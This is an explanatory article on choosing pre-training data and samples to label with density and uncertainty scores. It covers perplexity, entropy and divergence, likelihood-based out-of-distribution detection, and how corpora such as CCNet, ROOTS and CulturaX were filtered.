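# Selecting Pre-training Data and Samples to Label with Density and Uncertainty Scores

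## What are density and uncertainty scores, and why select data with them?

Data selection means choosing part of a larger body of data, called the pool, either for a model to train on or for people to label. The pool may contain billions of web pages or hundreds of thousands of unlabelled examples, and developers can rarely use all of it. Some developers select items with hand-written rules. Others use a trained model to compute a score for every item and keep the items whose scores fall in a chosen range. A density score measures how much data lies near an item, and an uncertainty score measures how unsure a model is about the item's correct label.

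### Pre-training, loss and perplexity

Large language models start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the text in a very large corpus, most of it from the web. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers start with a network with random weights, have it assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it, measure its error, and adjust the weights to make the actual text more probable (Greene, *Compression and Intelligence*, 2026). This is called self-supervised training because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label them (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). Later stages, together called post-training, let the model use the knowledge it gained in pre-training (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

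The measure of error is the loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm of that probability, and average the results over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given everything before it.

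Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, so the mean loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. With natural logarithms, the mean loss is about 1.386 and the perplexity is still exp(1.386) ≈ 4. Raschka notes that the base doesn't affect perplexity as long as the logarithm and the exponential use the same one.

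A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* calls this the average branching of the text. The 8 bits are the smallest size to which anyone could losslessly compress the four tokens for a recipient who has the same model, which is why Greene treats prediction and compression as one task. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, and a model gets close to 1 only on text it has almost memorised.

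The same perplexity formula can be used to measure models or to select data. To measure models, developers hold the text fixed and vary the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes this use and gives the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. From those figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. To select data, developers hold the model fixed and compute the perplexity of each document, which lets them rank the documents in the pool.

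The model that computes the scores is called the reference model, and it usually differs from the model later trained on the selected data. It can be large or very simple. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested reference models with 124 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) used a 5-gram model, which estimates the next token from counts of short token sequences, without a neural network.

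The choice of reference model matters because a text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. *Language Models (2023)* points out that perplexity tends to be lower the more a text resembles the reference model's training data. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that tokenization also affects the score. A perplexity threshold of 300 under one reference model therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed threshold under another.

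### Three kinds of score

Perplexity is a density score. A language model spreads probability over all possible texts, and it gives more of that probability to texts with low perplexity.

Another way to measure density uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers by which a model represents items so that similar items lie close together. The more close neighbours a document has, the denser the region it is in. A cookie notice that thousands of websites reuse with small changes would be in a very dense region. Density measured this way can disagree with perplexity. A thousand near-copies of a garbled list of keywords would lie close together and still have high perplexity under a model trained on clean prose, while a well-written article on an obscure subject could have low perplexity and hardly any close neighbours.

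Uncertainty over a label differs from loss because it can be computed without the right answer. Running text always contains the answer needed to compute a loss, but an unlabelled sample does not, so its score has to come from how the model divides its probability among the possible answers. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) used yes-or-no categories and ranked news items by how close the estimated probability of "yes" was to 0.5. An item at 0.52 would be near the top of the list for labelling and an item at 0.97 near the bottom. The score alone does not separate uncertainty due to what the model has yet to learn from uncertainty due to unpredictability in the data.

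### Two decisions: what to train on and what to label

Developers use density and uncertainty scores to decide which data is worth the computation needed to train a model on it, and which samples are worth a person's time to label.

*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017) proposes one score for both problems in machine translation. A team with too much translated text can use it to decide what to leave out of training, and a team with too little can use it to decide which untranslated sentences to send to a translator. The score measures how much adding a candidate sentence to those already chosen would lower the perplexity of a representative sample of the target text. Each added word carries a small penalty, while words that are common in the target text but still scarce among the chosen sentences bring a gain. A sentence is worth adding when its gain exceeds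 its penalty. Because the score depends on what has already been chosen, a sentence that repeats earlier choices loses most of its value.

Perplexity can also help choose what to label. *The KIT Motion-Language Dataset (2016)* pairs recordings of human movement with written descriptions. Its creators computed the perplexity of the descriptions they had already collected and more often requested further annotation for movements with high scores. They observed that a description could score high because the movement was under-represented or because the description contained errors. This ambiguity is the main difficulty with such scores, because rare, useful items and faulty ones need opposite treatment.

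Pre-training itself needs no labels, but *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes two points at which developers use them. Some developers filter the corpus with a classifier that rates documents for a quality such as educational value. The classifier learns from examples usually rated by another language model, and each new quality requires a fresh set of ratings. Post-training then relies on feedback in the form of example instructions with answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. Ordinary classifiers, which Lewis and Gale worked on, need labels from the start.

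### Why select at all

A training run has limited computation, so it can process only a limited number of tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore treat every selection method as a way to allocate a fixed token budget over the candidates. Because the budget is fixed, a bad document uses tokens that could have gone to a better one.

Web text also contains a lot of waste. It often comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of the web every month. When Wenzek and colleagues processed it in 2019, one snapshot held about 3 billion pages and 20 to 30 terabytes of plain text. Paragraphs repeated across pages made up 70% of that text, and many were navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact details. Deleting the repeats still left low-quality documents. Rules can catch some of these, such as pages with too many special characters, but Marion and colleagues point out that such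 rules can't replace a measure of each example's quality.

The main reason to choose which samples to label is that labels cost money, and the choice matters more when a category is rare. Lewis and Gale imagined a category that covers 1 text in 1,000 and a budget of 500 labels. A random sample of 500 texts would contain no member of the category about 61% of the time, and a classifier cannot learn to recognise a category from negative examples alone.

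### Two origins

Lewis and Gale, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced uncertainty sampling, which became the standard method for choosing samples to label. Earlier theoretical work had used two classifiers and had a person label the examples on which they disagreed. Lewis and Gale instead used a single classifier and selected the examples it was least certain about. Their method is an early form of active learning, which repeatedly uses a model to choose the next samples to label and then retrains it. They tested it on 319,463 newswire titles and ten rare categories. Each run began with 3 positive examples and added 4 titles a round for 249 rounds, reaching 999 titles. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 chosen titles produced a classifier as effective as one trained on 100,000 or more random titles, and in some cases the method reduced the number of labels needed 500-fold. Lewis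 and Gale advised caution about these figures. In six of the ten categories, the 999 titles produced a better classifier than the entire training set, which suggests that their training procedure handled large sets badly, so part of the reduction may come from a weak baseline. In one category, no strategy worked well.

Filtering training text with a language model began in speech recognition and translation, where developers had a little text of the kind they wanted and a lot of other text. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, credit the basic method to Lin and colleagues (1997) and Gao and colleagues (2002). Developers train a model on the wanted text, compute the perplexity of every candidate passage under it, and keep the passages below a threshold. Moore and Lewis tried this with proceedings of the European Parliament as the wanted text and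 a news corpus of 3.4 billion tokens as the pool. A model trained on the whole pool had a perplexity of 135 on held-out parliamentary text, compared with 124 for a model trained on the best-scoring 36%. Nine years later, Wenzek and colleagues applied the method at web scale, with Wikipedia as the wanted text and a separate reference model for each of 48 languages.

The two traditions favor opposite kinds of data. Uncertainty sampling selects items that the current model is unsure how to classify, whereas early perplexity filters keep the passages that a reference model predicts best. Both can be right because the models represent different things. The classifier represents what the system has learned so far, so its uncertainty points to gaps. The filter's reference model represents the text that the developers want, so high perplexity suggests that a passage is a different kind of text. A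 rule of thumb from one setting can therefore cause problems in the other.

### The random baseline

A selection method has to beat a random selection of the same size. Comparing it only with the full pool doesn't separate the effect of choosing the data from the effect of having less of it. If a model trained on a filtered 30% of the pool matches one trained on all of it, the filter may have found the best documents, or the pool may be so repetitive that any 30% would have worked as well. Distinguishing these explanations requires also training a model on a random 30%.

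As a control, Moore and Lewis trained models on random subsets of their news corpus. These always gave higher perplexity than the full corpus, so the fall in perplexity from 135 to 124 must have come from the choice of passages. Marion and colleagues likewise asked whether methods for pruning pre-training corpora are "any better than a random guess".

Random selection is a stronger baseline than it looks, because it roughly preserves the pool's proportions of topics and styles, while selecting by a score can unintentionally exclude a whole kind of text. Whether a score beats random selection also depends on how the trained model is evaluated. Xu and colleagues cite QuRating, a set of quality scores that Wettig and colleagues published in 2024. Selecting by writing style gave the lowest perplexity but little gain over uniform random selection on downstream tasks, meaning tasks other than predicting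 text like the training data.

Random selection also requires no scoring, whereas a reference model has to process the whole pool before training can begin. A simple model adds little computation. In the pass that scored the web pages for *CCNet*, the 5-gram model took 13% of the processor time, less than the removal of duplicate paragraphs. A neural reference model with billions of parameters needs far more computation per document, and a fair comparison would count that computation as part of the method. Xu and colleagues find that evidence on comparable end-to-end compute requirements is still limited.

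## What makes a document unlikely under a language model?

A perplexity filter can beat random selection only if perplexity correlates with something worth selecting for. But a document can have high perplexity for different reasons, which perplexity alone doesn't distinguish. The text may be unpredictable in itself, like a column of serial numbers, or it may follow rules that the model never learned, like a Finnish page under a model trained on English.

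### Entropy and divergence

A little algebra separates these causes. Let q be the source of the text, meaning the true probability distribution over the texts it produces, and let p be the reference model. The expected loss on text from q is

L = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) log q(x) gives

L = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

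H(q) is the entropy of the source q, the loss that would remain even if the model p matched the source perfectly. It is called irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty because training cannot remove it. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the mismatch between model and source. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. This extra loss is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, since it can shrink with training.

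Suppose a reference model predicts text one character at a time from an alphabet of 64 characters, and is tested on two kinds of text it has never seen. One is random strings in which every character is equally likely, and the other is ordinary prose in an unfamiliar language. The model finds no pattern in either, so it gives every character a probability of 1/64. Its loss on both is log₂ 64 = 6 bits per character, and its perplexity is 64. For the random strings, all 6 bits are entropy and the divergence is 0, because no model could predict them better. The prose is much more predictable. If the best possible model of the language would need only 2 bits per character, the 6 bits consist of 2 bits of entropy and 4 bits of divergence.

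With further training on enough text from both sources, the loss on the language would fall towards 2 bits, a perplexity of 4, while the loss on fresh random strings would stay at 6 bits. A developer would want to keep the language and discard the strings, but a perplexity ranking made before this training would put them side by side.

Irreducible uncertainty is a property of the source, not of any single document. A large model can memorise one random string after enough repeats, but that won't help it predict the next one. Since nobody knows q for web text, separating the two terms requires more information than a single loss, such as the loss of a second model or the loss after more training.

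### The two ends of the ranking

Real documents show the same ambiguity. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) ranked documents from C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, by their perplexity under five reference models of different sizes. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the range across the five models.

| Document | Share of C4 with lower perplexity |
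|---|---|
| Note on the Disknet, a networking device for the Amiga home computer | 97–99% |
| Article on a photo exhibition about the Adyar River in Chennai | 97–98% |
| Jumble of holiday greetings and comments | 90–97% |
| Advertisement for plumbers that keeps repeating the town's name | 5–28% |
| Four questions without answers | 3–13% |
| One bibliographic reference, repeated in several formats | 1–3% |

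A filter that keeps the documents with the lowest perplexity would discard the Disknet note and the river article along with the jumbled greetings. The note and the article are coherent and contain facts found on few other pages, while the greetings contain almost no information. The decomposition suggests that they rank together for different reasons. Much of the loss on the Disknet note probably comes from names and technical terms that a model could learn, whereas the order of the jumbled greetings follows no rule.

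At the other end, the plumbers' advertisement shows how repetition lowers the score. Its telephone number is hard to predict the first time but easy the second, because the model can copy it from earlier in the text. The same is true of the town's name and the bibliographic reference. The longer a page repeats itself, the more of its tokens have almost no loss.

These examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Sachdeva and colleagues picked them using the scores of their own method, Ask-LLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a passage is informative and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Some of the cases they cite against perplexity are also weaker than they describe. An article about giant lamps in Manchester, which they say has a high perplexity, ranks near the middle of the corpus under the two largest reference models. An error log from a game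 server, which they cite as nonsense that perplexity filters can select, has a higher perplexity than about 83% of the corpus under the largest model. And Ask-LLM's largest model ranks the repeated reference in the top 0.1%, even higher than perplexity does.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied outliers more systematically in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*. They drew 600,000 samples from Dolma, a corpus of mostly English web text, and compared perplexity with simple statistics of how common a document's tokens are, which they propose as a filter that needs less compute. The documents with the most extreme token statistics were mainly line breaks and spaces, text in other languages, special characters, or strings of nouns that didn't form sentences. The documents that were extreme only in perplexity looked like proper English, with a normal balance of grammatical and content words,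 but many were meaningless on a closer reading. Seo and colleagues conclude that perplexity detects subtle irregularities in well-formed text but may miss noise that is wholly unlike the training data.

Their numbers support that second point. The median perplexity was about 35. The 1,000 documents with the most common tokens, the group with all the line breaks, averaged 1.5. The 1,000 documents with the rarest tokens averaged about 4,700, but only 9 when the five highest and five lowest values were removed. So most documents in this group, which includes much of the foreign-language text, were easier to predict token by token than a typical page of the corpus. Text in another language can therefore fall at either end of the perplexity ranking.

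Larger and newer models still have the bias towards repetition. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a model with 13 billion parameters to score several sample texts. A text made of repetitions and a well-formed text with very simple words and grammar had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. For this reason, researchers who use perplexity to grade generated text now often pair it with a measure of variety. *RangeSWA* (2026), for instance, adds the share of repeated four-word sequences and a measure of how varied the vocabulary is. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) uses a single ratio, in which repeated word pairs lower the score even when perplexity is low.

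### Length and tokenisation

A document's perplexity depends partly on its length, regardless of its content. A model has almost no context for the opening words of a text, so it predicts them badly, and they make up more of the average in a short text. Suppose the loss is 6 bits for each of the first 20 tokens and 3 bits for each later one. A document of 40 tokens then averages 4.5 bits per token, a perplexity of about 23, while a document of 1,000 tokens in the same style averages 3.06 bits, a perplexity of about 8. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) measured this effect of context directly and found that the same kinds of sentence generally had lower perplexity with surrounding text than without it.

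The total probability of a document is a poor measure because every extra token lowers it, so long documents would always look unlikely. Cutting all documents into blocks of equal length, as Seo and colleagues did with blocks of 512 tokens, removes most of this problem.

Tokenisation affects the average loss per token by changing the number of tokens. If a surname has a total loss of 12 bits and the tokenizer stores it as one token, its average loss is 12 bits per token. If the tokenizer splits it into four pieces, the loss may be 9 bits on the first piece and 1 bit on each of the others, since the beginning of a name makes the rest easier to predict. The total is still 12 bits, but the average is now 3. Scripts that are rare in the tokenizer's training data often break into many small pieces like these, which may partly explain why the documents with rare tokens in Dolma had such low perplexity.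 Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens avoids this particular distortion.

### Unfamiliar data with high probability

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that image models can assign higher probability to foreign images, meaning images unlike anything in the training set, than to images like those in it. This is surprising because low probability seems like a natural sign that data is foreign, since a model trained to make its training data probable should have less probability left for everything else.

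A generative model called Glow, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Its loss was 3.464 bits per dimension on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on the house numbers, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images can't explain the difference. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

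The effect went in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than its own data. The high-scoring images were all simple. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, and making any image greyer raised its likelihood.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with the same decomposition into entropy and divergence. Foreign data from a source q looks more probable than data from the training source t whenever

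H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(t) + KL(t‖p)

Unfamiliar data can have a higher average likelihood per token than familiar data, even if it diverges much more from the model, as long as its entropy is low enough. For example, a machine-made template that the model has never seen might have 0.2 bits of entropy and 1 bit of divergence per token, which add up to a score of 1.2 bits. Familiar prose might have 2 bits of entropy and 0.3 bits of divergence, for a score of 2.3 bits, which makes it less likely than the template. The argument applies to discrete data such as text as well as to images.

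Researchers still dispute how much of the effect comes from entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate for images. They also concede that a perfect model would assign zero probability to images its source could never produce, so the high scores for house numbers suggest that poor fit is part of the problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews both poor fit and another explanation, that likelihoods mostly reflect low-level features, such as smooth patches of colour, that many image sets share.

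A model that fits its training data better is not always better at detecting foreign data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a simple example in one dimension. The training data follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the foreign data follows one centred on 2. A model centred on 0 fits the training data perfectly, but it assigns the same likelihood to −2 and +2, although the foreign source hardly ever produces −2. A model centred far to the left fits the training data terribly but separates the two sets as well as possible, because it assigns lower likelihood to points further right. Only someone who already knows where the foreign data lies could choose that model. In experiments with images, *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained models mostly detected foreign data better than fully trained ones.

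The closest parallel to text is DNA, which is also a sequence of discrete symbols. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on genetic sequences from known bacteria and used its likelihoods to detect sequences from unknown ones. When they compared one sequence of each kind, the unknown one had the lower likelihood only about 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The scores depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely between bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a particular one is new. Ren and colleagues compare such background statistics to very common words in a text, like "the" and "of", which can dominate the likelihood of a page even though its rarer words carry the subject matter.

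### Typical texts are not the most probable ones

Very high probability is also suspect because the most probable sequence can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence would almost never occur. Real sequences contain around 100 tails, because there are far more ways to arrange 100 tails than none. The all-heads sequence has a loss of 0.15 bits per toss, while typical sequences have a loss close to the coin's entropy of 0.47 bits per toss.

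Information theorists call the sequences with a loss close to the entropy the typical set. For a small tolerance ε, a sequence of N items belongs to it if

| −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H(p) | ≤ ε

For long sequences of independent items, nearly all the probability lies in the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average loss per item is close to its expected value. A page that repeats one phrase is a bit like an unbroken run of heads from a coin biased toward heads. The model gives the page a very high probability, but ordinary writing hardly ever looks like that. On this view, a document is suspicious if its loss is far from the usual value in either direction.

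Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They average the loss over a batch of new items, compare it with the average loss on the training data, and flag the batch if the gap exceeds a threshold set on held-out data. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 images.

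The test works well for groups of documents but much less well for single ones. It also fails outright when foreign data happens to have the same loss as typical training data. With one model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of letters, whatever the batch size. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR images almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as faces. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this happens because the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data. In the earlier example, a model trained on the random strings could give the unfamiliar language the same 6 bits, and the test would not flag it.

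A web corpus mixes legal notices, recipes, poems and chat, which differ in entropy, so the range of normal losses is wide. A document's loss falls outside that range only if the document is very strange or very repetitive.

### Likelihood ratios

The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose is to compare two models. Alongside the main model p, they train a background model r on the same data after replacing some of the letters at random, usually 10–20% of them. The noise destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves general statistics such as the share of G and C more or less intact. The score of a sequence is log p(x) − log r(x), and a low score marks it as foreign. Averaged over a source q, this comes to

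KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) appears in both losses and cancels out, so simple data no longer gains an advantage just from being simple. Random strings on which both models have a loss of 6 bits per character get a score of zero.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the ratio clearly beat the raw likelihood on both images and DNA. But the background model must fit foreign data about as well as it fits familiar data, because otherwise KL(q‖r) grows and the foreign data looks familiar again. Someone also has to choose the amount of noise, preferably using examples of foreign data, although Ren and colleagues found that simulated examples can work. Other researchers replace the background model with an image compressor such as PNG and use the compressed file's size as a rough measure of the image's complexity. Developers can use a similar difference between two losses to choose training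 examples.

The Disknet note and the jumbled greetings are both unlike most of C4, so even with a reliable detector of such text, a developer would not know whether to keep either one.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on the entropy explanation and manipulates the entropy of the inputs to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that ratios, typicality tests and related corrections are all limited because they reduce a model's response to one or a few numbers. Its alternative compares likelihoods from many points inside the model, but it tests whole batches rather than single items.

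## How is a corpus filtered by perplexity?

Developers who filter a corpus by perplexity have to choose a reference model and a range of scores to keep, and the right range depends on the model. Depending on the reference model, low perplexity can mean that a page reads like an encyclopedia or that it resembles the most common pages in the pool.

### The procedure

*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) presents the procedure as an algorithm that takes a pool, a selection rate r between 0 and 1, and a choice of low, medium or high perplexity band.

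1. Split the pool at random into one part for training the reference model and another part to select from.
2. Train the reference model on the first part, starting from random weights.
3. Compute the perplexity of every document in the other part.
4. Turn each perplexity into a percentile, meaning the share of documents that score no higher.
5. Keep the documents in the chosen band. The low band runs from 0 to r, the medium band from 0.5 − r/2 to 0.5 + r/2, and the high band from 1 − r to 1.
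6. Train the final model on the documents kept, again from random weights.

Without the random split, a document's rank would depend partly on whether the reference model was trained on it. Seo and colleagues trained their reference model on a random half of the corpus but scored all of it, so their scores have this flaw. It probably doesn't matter much, because a model with 137 million parameters is likely to memorise too little. Developers who use a ready-made reference model skip the first two steps, but often can't tell whether the model was trained on the pool.

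Suppose a pool holds ten documents with the invented perplexities below, and the selection rate is 50%.

| Rank | Document | Perplexity | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cookie notice repeated many times | 2 | kept | – | – |
| 2 | Software licence | 6 | kept | – | – |
| 3 | Encyclopedia article on a river | 12 | kept | kept | – |
| 4 | News report | 15 | kept | kept | – |
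| 5 | Recipe | 19 | kept | kept | – |
| 6 | Product review | 24 | – | kept | kept |
| 7 | Gardening forum thread | 31 | – | kept | kept |
| 8 | Poem in dialect | 55 | – | – | kept |
| 9 | Notes on repairing a rare radio | 90 | – | – | kept |
| 10 | Garbled list of keywords | 400 | – | – | kept |

The medium band covers the 25th to the 75th percentile. It is the only band that excludes both the repeated notice and the garbled keywords, but it also excludes the poem and the radio notes. With ten documents it can't be exactly centred, so it drops two from one end and three from the other. At a selection rate of 30%, it would run from the 35th to the 65th percentile and keep only ranks 4 to 6.

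The filter uses only the order of the scores. If the garbled list had a perplexity of 40,000 instead of 400, each band would keep the same documents. Ranking by loss would also give the same bands, because perplexity rises with loss.

Papers differ on which documents they call "top". Marion and colleagues use the word for the documents with the highest perplexity, while the "top 25%" in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) is the quarter with the lowest perplexity.

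### Reference models trained on curated text

Moore and Lewis used the older design, which trains the reference model on the kind of text developers want, so the score measures similarity to that text. Wenzek and colleagues trained their reference models and a tokenizer on Wikipedia. These 5-gram models predict each token from the four before it. Many five-token sequences on a web page never occur in Wikipedia, so for those the models use counts of shorter sequences, with a correction called Kneser–Ney smoothing.

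The software then sorts the pages in each language by perplexity and divides them into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. Wenzek and colleagues found journalism and other well-written pages in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums. Because some of the tail could be useful for specific applications, they kept it and deleted no pages based on perplexity. Later developers did use such scores to delete documents.

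To check the ranking, they trained word vectors (embeddings of single words) on each third and tested them on analogies. The English vectors scored 77.9 with the head, 74.2 with the middle and 62.0 with the tail. The Polish scores fell in the same order, from 65.3 to 62.8 to 59.9. So the higher-ranked text was more useful, at least for this task. They didn't test a random sample of the same size, so the results don't show how much better the head is than unfiltered text.

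Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, used perplexity scores to remove documents. They built the 1.6-terabyte corpus for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and took 38% of it from an existing web crawl in 13 languages. For each language, they trained a 5-gram model on the openings of Wikipedia articles. Native speakers then chose the highest perplexity to allow, using a tool that showed how each cut-off affected sample documents. They set lenient limits so that the corpus would stay diverse and not resemble Wikipedia too closely.

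There was no lower limit on perplexity. Separate filters removed pages with too much repetition, including some that a lower limit would have caught. All the filters combined removed between 5.2% of the documents in Basque and 48.8% in Bengali.

N-gram filters are still in use. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) applied one as the last filter in its cleaning pipeline, after text rules, language identification and a quality classifier, to catch badly encoded text and extraction errors that the earlier filters had missed. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, describe perplexity filtering as common for multilingual corpora, but note that FineWeb-2, which they regard as the state of the art, relies mainly on hand-written rules.

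### Reference models trained on the pool

In the newer design, the reference model is trained on a random sample of the pool itself. Ankner and colleagues describe the resulting perplexity as closer to an estimate of a document's difficulty. A low score means the text follows patterns common in the pool, whether or not those patterns are worth learning.

Suppose that 5% of a pool is spam written from one template. A model trained on Wikipedia will probably give the spam a high perplexity because the template isn't in its training data, while a model trained on the pool will give it a low one because its training data includes thousands of copies. A filter that keeps low-perplexity text would then remove the spam if it used the Wikipedia model and keep it if it used the pool-trained model. But the Wikipedia model may also lead the filter to remove good forum posts, by giving high perplexity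 to posts that would get low perplexity from the pool-trained model.

This helps explain why developers keep different parts of the ranking. Those who use a Wikipedia model usually discard the documents with the highest perplexity. Marion et al. and Ankner et al. worked with pools that had already passed through rule-based filters. They compared keeping the low, medium or high band, and got their best results from medium or high perplexity.

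The choice of perplexity band is separate from the choice of reference model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reused the Wikipedia-based tokenizer and 5-gram model from ROOTS to filter the C4 corpus. It tried keeping the lowest 25% of perplexities (44 billion tokens), the lowest 50% (89 billion), and the 25th to 75th percentiles (also 89 billion).

A ready-made language model doesn't fit either design neatly, because it was trained on a broad mixture of text rather than on the pool or a small curated source. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of Chinese legal models, scored its data with Qwen-3-4B-base, a general-purpose model, to get one measure of quality for very different sources. It reported a clear correlation between high perplexity and poor quality.

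### Size, training and text of the reference model

Marion and colleagues found that larger reference models ranked the data more usefully, up to the largest they tested, which had 52 billion parameters. Ankner and colleagues instead used a model with 125 million parameters to select data for final models with 1 billion and 3 billion. They argued that using a scoring model smaller than the final model is realistic, because developers of the next generation of models will train models larger than any they could use for scoring.

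The reference model doesn't have to finish its training. Marion and colleagues took scores from checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. With scores from a checkpoint trained on 14% of the data, it hardly mattered which band they kept, so those scores carried little information. Scores from a checkpoint trained on 55% of the data worked about as well as those from a fully trained model.

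They also compared two reference models of the same size, one trained on Wikipedia and one on Common Crawl. The Wikipedia model gave better results when they kept the middle or top of the ranking. So Wikipedia can be a good training text for the reference model even when developers don't want to keep the most Wikipedia-like documents.

### Documents or fixed-length sequences

Wenzek and colleagues computed perplexity for each paragraph and sorted whole pages. Marion and colleagues joined their documents end to end, with a marker after each one, and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, the longest input their models accept. This evens out the effect of length on perplexity and matches the format the final model will read.

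The drawback is that a sequence can contain the end of one document and the start of another, which then receive the same score. Filtering can also remove the middle of a long document but keep its beginning and end.

Seo and colleagues measured how much the length of the scored text matters for their filter, which scores documents by token frequencies. They took the most extreme 10% of 512-token blocks and joined each to other blocks at random. About 81% of the extreme blocks ended up in a 1,024-token block that was also extreme, and about 73% in an extreme 2,048-token block. The filter can therefore miss a bad passage if it is scored together with enough good text.

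### One threshold or one per language

The same perplexity can be ordinary in one language and extreme in another. Wenzek and colleagues found that scores were tightly clustered in some languages and widely spread in others. They attributed this mainly to how much Wikipedia text was available to train each language's model, not to the quality of the web pages. Their English model, for example, had about 45 times as much training text as their Gujarati one. A single threshold for all languages would therefore penalise some of them for having a weak reference model, so Wenzek and colleagues divided each language's pages into thirds by perplexity.

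Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) needed thresholds for the 167 languages in *CulturaX*. They objected that the hand-set limits in ROOTS required experienced native speakers and relied on samples of only a few thousand documents per language. Some of those limits lay almost outside the range of the full data, so the filters removed almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues instead cut each language at the 90th percentile of perplexity, after comparing cut-offs from the 75th to the 95th percentile on a sample of languages.

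A cut at the 90th percentile of perplexity removes a tenth of the documents from every language, even if one language has mostly clean pages and another is half spam. A fixed perplexity limit can remove more from the language with more spam, but only if the limit is well chosen.

*FineWeb2* (2025) addresses the same problem for rule-based filters. It compares several ways of adapting an English threshold to other languages, such as leaving it unchanged, removing the same share of documents, or staying the same number of standard deviations from the mean. Different methods worked best for different groups of filters. The comparison didn't cover perplexity, but it suggests that developers should test a threshold rule for each score instead of assuming one rule suits them all.

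### The cost of scoring

N-gram models take little compute to run. Wenzek and colleagues processed a whole snapshot of Common Crawl in about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores, and tokenizing the text took more than twice as much processor time as running the 5-gram model. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) gives a speed of 1,818 queries per millisecond for KenLM, the software library behind these n-gram filters. If each token needs one query, scoring 6 billion tokens would take about 55 minutes, plus tokenization time.

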